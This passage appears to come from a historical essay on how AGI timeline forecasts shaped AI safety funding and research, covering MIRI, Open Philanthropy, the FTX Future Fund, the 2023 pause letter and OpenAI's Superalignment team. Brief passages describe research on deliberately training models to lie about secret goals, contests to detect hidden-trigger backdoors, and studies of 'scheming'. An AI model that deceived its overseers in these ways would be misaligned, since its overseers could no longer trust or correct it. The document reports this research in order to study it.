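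The choice of subject is harder to reconcile with the forecast. MIRI had said that shorter timelines made AGI more likely to resemble existing machine learning, but it then looked for a replacement for machine learning's central method. It did so, Soares explained, because an AGI built on the principles of existing systems would be too opaque to align. If he was right, MIRI had little choice, but its plan could then work only if the research succeeded quickly and the leading developers changed how they built AI.

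MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. It had already kept some of the new work private in 2017, and by the end of 2018 researchers needed a specific reason to release anything. MIRI did this partly to save time, since writing for outsiders is slow and Soares doubted that half-finished ideas would help them. It also wanted to avoid the risk of making AI more powerful. Some ideas would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation and doesn't make computers any faster. Others might be like probability theory, which doesn't sort pictures by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Researchers couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea they were about to have, and some reported that they held back from thinking about whole areas.

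These two reasons depend on opposite forecasts. Speed matters most if AGI is close, whereas a theoretical insight takes years to make AI more powerful. Soares acknowledged that the danger of publishing mattered less if timelines were short, but he kept the policy because he didn't want one that was safe only in that case. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise funds and get scientific feedback.

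In a December 2017 appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) described a plan in two steps. Developers would first build an AGI with the minimum abilities needed to end the period of acute danger, and humanity would then take its time deciding what sort of future it wanted. MIRI thought it would be catastrophic for people to make irreversible decisions about the long-term future under strong time pressure. Mike Hulme later made a similar complaint about climate emergencies, but he did not propose a powerful new technology as the solution.

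### "Largely failed"

A sharp rise in cryptocurrency prices helped fund MIRI's expansion. MIRI (2018) reported raising $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, with about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. MIRI wrote that the windfall let it proceed with far more confidence. It planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, and by the end of that period it had added eight, with a ninth about to start (MIRI, 2019). Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to over $7.4 million in 2020.

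In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares announced that the main project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. He wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" because AGI might come soon, and slow progress was part of the reason for abandoning the project.

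This is the clearest case in these years of a forecast changing what researchers did. If they had expected to have thirty years, three slow years would have been a normal start for basic research. But the forecast was only part of the reason, as people often give up projects they have lost faith in. Some of Soares's colleagues still hoped to rescue the theory, and some of them kept trying. MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders could not judge whether it had needed more time or a better idea.

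MIRI was just as pessimistic about the methods that were popular elsewhere, so it did not adopt them. It continued the slower agent foundations research it had begun in 2014, which outlasted the newer programme that had started in a hurry. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published a new way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one has considered.

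It had lost some attention in the meantime. MIRI graded its own published research each year from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"). Its work on logical uncertainty and world-models scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. For 2017 Soares predicted a 2, partly because of how researchers were dividing their time, and the work scored 2. But research on how an agent can trust a successor scored 4 when he had predicted 1, so the loss was uneven.

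### Experiments on systems that existed

Open Philanthropy responded to similar forecasts by funding machine learning research. Dewey's technical priorities were reliability (making sure a system behaves in new situations as it did in training) and reward learning (getting a system to work out what people want). Reward learning matters because most things people care about are harder to measure, and so harder to specify as a goal, than the amount of money in a bank account.

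Dewey's favourite recent example was a method for learning from human feedback, which the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind published jointly in 2017. An AI system tries various behaviours, a person rates them, and the ratings guide what the system learns. MIRI had treated learning human values mainly as a theoretical question in 2014, but by 2017 researchers could try a version of it and see what went wrong. OpenAI later used human feedback to train ChatGPT.

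Chris Olah and others had also begun their interpretability research before MIRI changed its forecast. Researchers could not have done much of either kind of work ten years earlier, however urgent they thought it was, because no systems were good enough to be worth rating or examining.

MIRI wrote its machine learning agenda only two years after its theoretical one, whereas theory in conservation biology took twenty years to start losing influence. The speed of MIRI's change is a sign that a new technique or a shorter timeline contributed to it, as well as disappointment with theory.

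Dewey's main strategy was to build an academic field. He argued that this was one of the best options even if timelines were short, because doctoral students in machine learning already had most of the necessary skills. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to groups under Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and it planned a fellowship for students. Dewey had met some researchers who thought ordinary AI development would solve alignment along the way, and others who thought people needed to "get started yesterday". Most were in between. He thought building the field would do no harm if the problem turned out to be easy.

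In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a more elaborate forecast, a report based on "biological anchors". According to Open Philanthropy's summary, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could automate the hardest and most important human tasks, and when better algorithms, cheaper computing and bigger budgets would make the training affordable. Karnofsky summarised the idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast by observing that nobody had yet built an AI system that did as much computation per second as a human brain, and that someone probably would within the century.

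His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, worried that a method with so many steps might be missing one that would ruin the result. Yudkowsky had asked whether anyone had correctly predicted a new AI ability from a calculation based on biology. Karnofsky replied that hardly anyone had tried. He thought the method gained some support from deep learning having taken off when networks were about the size of insect or small animal brains, though he admitted that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The report came too late to explain the grants of 2017, and people found its premise believable largely because deep learning had already worked.

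### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

*Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* (Karnofsky, 2018) reports that Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million for AI risk in 2017. The organization's largest AI grant that year, $30 million, was for OpenAI rather than a particular research project. Three grants for technical safety research, to MIRI, a Berkeley laboratory and a Stanford professor, totaled $6.5 million.

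Dewey called the OpenAI grant "a really active partnership". Karnofsky later said on the podcast that it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, which let Open Philanthropy help govern the laboratory at a crucial early stage. The reasoning resembles MIRI's. If AGI might come soon, the organisations that will build it may already exist, and influence over one of them in its early years is worth paying for.

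Critics thought the grant did harm because OpenAI had advanced AI and helped create excitement about it, which left less time to prepare. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad, all else being equal. But he argued that OpenAI had set some good precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. Funding given because time is short may leave even less time, so *S*(*T*) in the earlier calculation depends partly on the funder's own grants.

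People dispute how much difference the money made. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant, who had looked at correspondence from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The participant thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money sooner instead. Another participant compared advanced AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive result. On those figures, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one success, but it adds almost nothing to the chances of a laboratory that can already afford a thousand draws. OpenAI's first donors had offered up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect was probably small if that money was really available.

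The benefits are just as hard to measure. The first participant wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it was difficult to show what he had changed.

### What moved the research

Progress in deep learning is a reason to doubt that shorter forecasts caused the turn to existing systems. AlphaGo and similar successes shortened people's timelines and also gave researchers systems to experiment on, so both changes would have happened in the same years even if neither had affected the other.

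The order of events supports this. MIRI wrote in its 2017 update that it had already been moving in both of its new directions for various reasons. It attributed its closer ties to the laboratories partly to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had made outreach to AI researchers in general seem less necessary. MIRI's machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, also came before the new forecast. It describes eight problems, such as how to get a system to look for a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic. Taylor and colleagues justified the list by citing recent progress in AI and topics that "appear tractable today".

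In 2017, MIRI put less effort into its machine learning agenda even as its timelines got shorter. This is the best evidence against the forecast as a cause of the turn to existing systems, because shorter timelines should have led MIRI to put more effort into systems like those. MIRI had been drawn to machine learning because the work seemed tractable. It moved away after finding the agenda harder to make progress on than its other research, and the people working on it left for other projects.

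Donors' preferences are a weaker explanation, at least for MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a $500,000 grant in 2016, made "despite strong reservations" about MIRI's research. A year later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support. MIRI had its best fundraising year as it moved further from machine learning, when it should have struggled to raise money if donors had been pushing everyone towards that field.

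Open Philanthropy's preferences affected universities more. Dewey spent a lot of time with professors finding projects that would suit both sides, because the funder's interests were unusual and hard to explain. After one workshop, he was pleased that academics were exploring ideas close to their earlier work, but from an angle nearer to what he thought alignment would need. The funder had a modest influence on the choice of problems, which was easier to exert because machine learning researchers already had the relevant skills.

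Open Philanthropy's judgement was not independent of the laboratories, either. Some of its technical advisers worked at laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind, which had large models and good reasons to study them. Learning from human feedback might make a future AGI safer, but it also makes current products do what their users want, so a laboratory would have had reason to develop it even if everyone there had expected AGI in 2100.

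## 2020 to 2022: forecasts, prizes and career advice build a field

In 2020 a student who thought advanced AI might arrive within a few decades had few ordinary ways to start a career in AI safety. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that the field still had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the large machine learning conferences. By the summer of 2022 such a student could apply for a paid summer course, enter a prize competition or get a grant to leave another job.

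*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, First Monday, 2024) argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one AI safety community. The groups share an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now). The paper treats AI safety as an epistemic community, social scientists' term for a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It also examines the community's epistemic culture, meaning the everyday practices by which members decide what to study and what to believe.

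To learn how this community maintains itself, Ahmed and colleagues examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums and takes a job building language models. She later realises that the people who shaped her decisions are also shaping what companies and governments think about AI. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the researchers worked, gives this wider influence as the reason for studying the culture behind the community's claims.

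The study is qualitative and doesn't count how many people followed the student's path. It also mostly leaves out AI ethics and other parallel communities. It can therefore show how a belief about timing might spread, but not whether AI safety is more closed than other small fields.

### Recruiting against a deadline

Career advice uses timelines to help people decide what to do after graduation, and one option is to recruit others. The usual reasoning is that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The forum essay *Now What* calls this a "pyramid scheme argument" and adds that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

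The argument also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. Suppose a researcher can either work alone until it arrives in *T* years, or spend the first year finding two recruits who then need three years of training. Working alone produces *T* years of research. Recruiting produces (*T* − 1) + 2(*T* − 4) = 3*T* − 9. If AI is ten years away, recruiting produces 21 years of research, compared with 10 from working alone. If it is four years away, recruiting produces only 3, compared with 4, because the recruits finish training just as AI arrives.

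Building a field therefore makes most sense if the timeline is fairly long, but telling students that time is short probably attracts more of them. Dewey's plan to recruit doctoral students in machine learning partly avoided this problem, because those students needed less training.

### Forecasts for funders

Forecasting put the belief in a form that funders could use. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, treated forecasting as a research subject in its own right, to help people plan work on AI safety and governance. Few people had worked on the subject, and nobody had published an overview of it. To decide which questions and methods deserved priority, the team used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts recommended a wide variety of methods.

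Funders needed forecasts partly because they had little other evidence to guide them. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that an environmental charity can measure carbon dioxide emissions, water quality or biodiversity. AI safety funders have no such measures, and if no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell which grant prevented it. Grantmakers therefore use indirect signs of success, chosen according to what they already believe about the danger. A funder who expects AI soon will tend to count a quick result as a success, but may wait many years to find out whether it mattered.

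Donors and researchers were also close to each other and to the companies. Campos and Schiff compare this to environmental activists and oil executives being close friends. They think this closeness helped the community influence the companies, but may have discouraged funders from paying for anything the companies would find hostile. Open Philanthropy's opinions mattered a great deal because it had given the field a total of $330 million by 2023.

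The money went mainly to technical work. AI safety researchers presented their cause as a set of technical problems, which few people can help with, whereas climate change and animal welfare campaigners presented theirs early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, draws on Ahmed and colleagues' account to describe the same technical emphasis. Urgency probably didn't cause this emphasis, since MIRI was already writing about mathematics when it gave no timeline. Campos and Schiff suggest that the movement's origins among intellectuals, rather than activists, had more to do with it.

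### A fund in a hurry

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it would give away at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund asked for "massively scalable" projects that could eventually spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it gave applicants three weeks to apply.

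By mid-June, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, while effective altruism received $34 million. The fund supported all four sites that Ahmed and colleagues later studied.

| Site | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Forums | Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, hosts conferences and maintains offices | $2 million |
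| Career advice | Non-trivial Pursuits, to help students plan careers working on the world's most pressing problems | $1 million |
| Forecasting | AI Impacts, to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform people | up to $250,000 |
| Research | Ought, to build a research assistant based on a language model, as a way of studying human supervision of AI | $5 million |
| Research | Lionel Levine of Cornell University, for alignment theory | $1.5 million |
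| Prizes | The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find neural networks with hidden triggers that change their behaviour | $50,000 |

Another grant paid for up to 100 students to spend nine weeks learning machine learning and AI safety. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly on AI safety. The fund also put $30,000 into prizes for papers on adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Computer vision researchers already studied this, but the judges were to favour papers more relevant to long-term threats, so the prizes could reward researchers for moving the subject slightly towards the funder's concerns.

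The fund moved quickly by letting other people find projects. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes "regrantors", part-time grantmakers who each received a budget to spend within about six months. More than 100 people eventually took part, and the fund did not publish their names. Its staff checked recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Regrantors were responsible for 60 of the 76 AI grants. Outside AI, the fund once approved a grant within 24 hours so that a law student could choose biosecurity over a law firm's job offer.

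The fast open call did not bring in many outsiders. Most of the promising applications came from people already working on the fund's subjects or already in the effective altruism community, although the fund had hoped to attract technology founders who had read a book like Ord's *The Precipice* and wanted to start something. One commenter on the forum suggested three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable idea. That seems right, and it means a short deadline can make a field more insular even when the funder wants the opposite. The regrantors did better at finding unfamiliar projects, though only within their own networks.

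Some of the largest grants also went to organisations with ties to the fund's leaders. Fortune (2022) reported grants of $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which listed two members of the fund's team, Nick Beckstead and Will MacAskill, as advisers.

### A prize for changing the funder's mind

In September 2022 Beckstead, who ran the fund, offered large prizes to anyone who could change his personal forecasts about AI, which he described as fair betting odds. For the prize, AGI meant roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the economy as much as such AI would.

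| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |
| Existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

The estimates imply a 20% to 60% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying by 15% gives a 3% to 9% chance that AGI will be developed by then and cause such a catastrophe.

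Beckstead's forecasts don't explain why the fund was in such a hurry. On his odds, a twenty-year research programme begun in 2023 had about an 80% chance of finishing before AGI, although he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years. In its launch announcement, the fund said it was moving fast because it was new, had a lot of money and wanted to find out which ways of giving it away would work on a large scale. The fastest funder in the field therefore had a fairly long timeline, so its grants are poor evidence that a belief in imminent AGI was driving the money.

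Beckstead wrote that better forecasts could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, and that its interest in AI might turn out to be "a misguided sideshow". Funders rarely offer $1.5 million for arguments against one of their top priorities. He also wanted to test whether experts who dismissed such forecasts could easily expose the errors if given a reason to. A panel of forecasters with good records on shorter-term questions would review some of the entries and could award its own prizes.

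But a critic would probably still have had to impress the community to win, because Beckstead expected a winning entry to attract a lot of positive attention or to reach him through people the fund trusted. Entrants could publish anywhere, and the fund would then link to their work from the Effective Altruism Forum. Beckstead's own estimates relied heavily on reports from Open Philanthropy, his former employer, including Ajeya Cotra's on biological anchors. He said he cited them because they were good and he knew them well. The two funders' agreement about timing was therefore weaker evidence than if they had made their forecasts independently.

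### November 2022

FTX went bankrupt about six weeks before the prize's closing date, so nobody found out whether the prize would have changed anything. The fund's whole team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned. The fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised, and the team wrote to grantees that they regretted the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" many grantees were now in. Philosophy News' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* reported that the projects at risk included several in philosophy, mainly on AI, effective altruism and the long-term future.

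Beckstead added a note to the prize announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced*, one contestant said they had spent a couple of weeks on the arguments about AI risk and planned to spend five more. Open Philanthropy later announced a similar contest for 2023. The new contest helped people who were writing essays, but someone who had turned down a job because of a grant could not so easily reverse that decision.

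Campos and Schiff cite the collapse as an example of the danger of depending on a few rich donors. It is hard to tell from the collapse how much of the field depended on this donor, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month and interest in AI risk rose sharply. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. It might have shrunk without ChatGPT, or without Open Philanthropy's money.

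### A small world

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, criticises the kind of field these years produced. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few places, and many are friends or partners. The essay argues that this makes it easy to mistake groupthink for truth and lets a few ideas dominate. It cites a comparison between research on "scheming" AI and experiments fifty years ago that tried to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language, and people who already fear rogue AI may be just as ready to see signs of it in ambiguous results.

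Researchers often defend the field's informal ways of working by pointing to how soon AGI might arrive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Three months is an eighth of the time left if AGI is two years away, but only an eightieth if it is twenty years away. On Beckstead's forecast, researchers in 2022 could usually have waited that long.

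There is also evidence that the deadline wasn't the main reason some researchers didn't publish at machine learning conferences. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the explanations that researchers outside universities had given him. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Of these, only being too busy has much to do with time. Researchers may have found urgency a convenient defence for habits that formed when most people in the field thought they had decades.

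*Epistemics*, an essay critical of effective altruism, notes that young authors without advanced degrees in their subjects wrote many of the movement's central texts, and suggests that traditional scholarship might deserve more deference. Stirling and Burgman see the opposite problem in crisis disciplines, where distinguished individuals can receive too much deference. Both complaints would be easier to answer if outsiders regularly checked the work.

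For a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded the papers alone. The sample included no papers from other parts of machine learning, so the result can't show that alignment researchers are unusually lax.

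Critics also blame insularity for the rediscovery of old work. Transformer reports that language researchers are frustrated by newcomers to interpretability who "reinvent" existing methods. But fairness researchers, who worked in universities and published at conferences, also rediscovered fifty-year-old definitions, so peer review evidently doesn't prevent rediscovery. Insularity better explains the gap between safety and ethics researchers, who mostly write papers with people on their own side.

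The best defence of the community is that it had no established institutions to rely on. Campos and Schiff explain that its first funders could not look for people with the right degrees because no university offered them. The funders paid for courses, forums and training programmes because the subject had none. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and government funders still had little interest in it. Fairness researchers also had to build an institution, but FAccT could recruit from computer science and law departments that already took discrimination seriously.

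This defence works well for 2005, fairly well for 2015 and less well for 2022. By then Open Philanthropy had been paying for alignment research at Berkeley and Montreal for years, and the Future Fund could find a Cornell professor to support. Funders could have set aside some money for strangers to replicate important results, or given people outside the community more than three weeks to apply.

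## 2023: extinction becomes a public emergency

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

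The 2023 letter quoted a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and added, "That point is now." The institute's 2015 letter had given no forecast and had not asked anyone to stop anything.

Laboratories and independent experts were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

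Six months is probably long enough to agree on some tests, but it is hard to see how anyone could have proved an advanced system safe in that time, given that MIRI had recently abandoned one approach after about three years of work. A pause increases slack by adding half a year to T, which helps only if L is already close to T. No leading laboratory paused, so nobody found out what the experts would have produced.

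### A reply from the people it cited

The first source in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. They had argued that language models string together likely words without understanding them, and repeat the prejudices in the text they learn from. The letter cited them to support a sentence about the risks of "human-competitive intelligence", although they held nearly the opposite view of these models.

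Researchers whose work the letter cited objected within days. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She also pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". This was a serious defect because the letter asked for a halt to building such systems.

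Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and that AI could make those dangers worse without matching human intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing researchers did not mean the researchers endorsed the letter.

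The criticism that the letter ignored present harms was partly unfair, since the letter also mentioned propaganda and job losses, and asked for watermarks on AI output and liability for harm. But its main demand was to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4, which did not exist yet. A pause would not have helped people harmed by existing systems, such as defendants given wrong risk scores.

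### One sentence about extinction

In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit based in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It set no deadline and did not mention a pause. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement should "open up discussion".

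The signatories of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Signing did not require the laboratory heads to stop training new models, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they were willing to do than of what they were willing to say. Still, industry leaders rarely tell the public that their product might kill everyone.

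The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, making a long-horizon argument. He said the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was "not too early" to set up institutions so that AI risks would not catch people off guard. He wanted people to discuss AI the way nuclear scientists had discussed the atomic bomb before anyone built one. MIRI could have made the same argument in 2014, but the 2023 statement had Sam Altman among its signatories.

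### Superalignment

Five weeks later, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a new team to do the work. They thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and might lead to human extinction. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

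OpenAI aligned its chatbots with human feedback, but people would not be able to judge the work of something much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and have it work on the harder problem. To make sure they could trust this automated researcher, they would:

1. train it with the help of other AI systems, which would point out problems that human raters might miss, and study how it behaved on tasks nobody could check;
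2. search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings;
3. deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether these methods caught them.

Leike explained the third step in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). The team would give a model a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and train it to lie consistently about that goal. If the team's methods missed the lie, they would probably miss a dangerous one too.

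He also explained why he wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the work. If people still do a share *h* of the research, and the machines' share takes almost no time, output rises by a factor of 1/*h*. Automating 90% of the work multiplies output by 10, and 99.9% by 1,000. It was too late to start the research decades ahead of need, so OpenAI proposed to shorten the lead time instead. But if people have to check a tenth of the work before they trust it, the speedup is at most tenfold, however many machines are used.

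Filan also objected that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand deception well, so an AI that could do the job might already be dangerous. He asked what would be left to solve if OpenAI already knew how to align that system. Leike answered that the system could do small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, without having long-term goals of its own. He said that making it safer might also make it less capable, but that this mattered less for an internal research tool than for a product with competitors. He thought aligning a far smarter system would still raise many new problems, and he did not claim to know what the solution would look like.

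Leike expected automation to help alignment more than it helped the rest of AI research, because the alignment field was smaller. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on making AI more powerful. Giving each group 10,000 machine researchers would make the two nearly equal in size, but if a company divided the machines in proportion to its staff, alignment would be as far behind as before. Machine researchers run on computer chips, so the plan depended on how the chips were divided between the two groups.

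### What the deadline changed

The four-year deadline was a goal rather than a forecast. Leike told Filan that he wanted it to be ambitious but still feel achievable, and that he wanted results that would be useful even if AI improved very quickly. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques to use, and by mid-2026 it should have mostly finished the automated researcher, which left a year for superintelligence. If AI progressed more slowly, there might be no model good enough to serve as the automated researcher, but the problem would also be less urgent. Leike said that if the team missed the deadline, it would have to tell the public.

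Much of the research plan predated the deadline. OpenAI's alignment team had previously had two parts. One worked on the company's best current models, and after ChatGPT's success that work spread to other teams and occupied more than a hundred people. The other, which essentially became Superalignment, studied what Leike called "a problem that we don't have yet". OpenAI had used an emergency framing to expand research with a long-horizon purpose. It also invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch. Such moves usually carry a pivot penalty, but Leike thought their skills would transfer.

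The main published result came in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger student. The researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, label the answers to language tasks, mistakes included, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

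share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and GPT-4 would score 90% with correct labels, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically did about that well. When the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap, which would be a score of almost 84% in this example.

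The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products. The analogy is also imperfect, because a person supervising a superintelligence may make quite different mistakes from those of a small language model. But the experiment allowed researchers to study a question about a hypothetical machine using existing models. The team published the work five months after its launch.

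### Twenty per cent of what?

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned two days later, and the company disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers had routinely refused its requests for more. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

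The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. Because the promise was based on OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, the team's share could shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year at that point and its capacity then doubled annually, a team with 20 units a year would go from a fifth of the company's computing power to a fortieth after three years. With 5 units a year, it would go from a twentieth to less than 1%.

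Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher who left around that time, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

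OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing models under development. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reports OpenAI's explanation that it had folded the researchers into its broader research division. That has some merit, since Leike himself had wanted to learn whether his methods helped with the next model, but researchers spread across a company have no budget of their own to defend.

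The deadline probably helped recruitment and drew attention, but it did not protect the work from a company that needed the same chips for its products.

### A start-up inside government

Leike had told Filan that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI, because people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. The British government was already hiring people to do some of that checking from outside the company. In April 2023 it committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. That was more than a third of what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by then.

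The UK government modelled its new AI taskforce on one it had created for the COVID-19 emergency. According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the new body would copy the agility and delegated authority of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's vaccines. Hogarth, an investor, reported directly to the prime minister.

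When Hogarth arrived in June, his department had one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, who had paused his PhD to take the job. By September his team, now called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), was "a start-up inside government" with experts from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. Bengio and Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, alongside the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience, which had risen from 3 to over 50 in eleven weeks. It's an odd measure, since hiring one veteran can double it, but he had plainly hired faster than governments usually do.

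The government committed the taskforce's funding a month before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have prompted it, but it may have influenced how the money was used. The taskforce's original mission also included finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the British AI industry. Those jobs stayed with the ministry when the research team became a separate institute devoted to safety.

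### Bletchley

A week before the government's AI Safety Summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak read out the extinction statement in a speech at the Royal Society (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen. His conclusion was "not to rush to regulate", because lawmakers could not write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Instead, the government would test models so that companies were not "marking their own homework".

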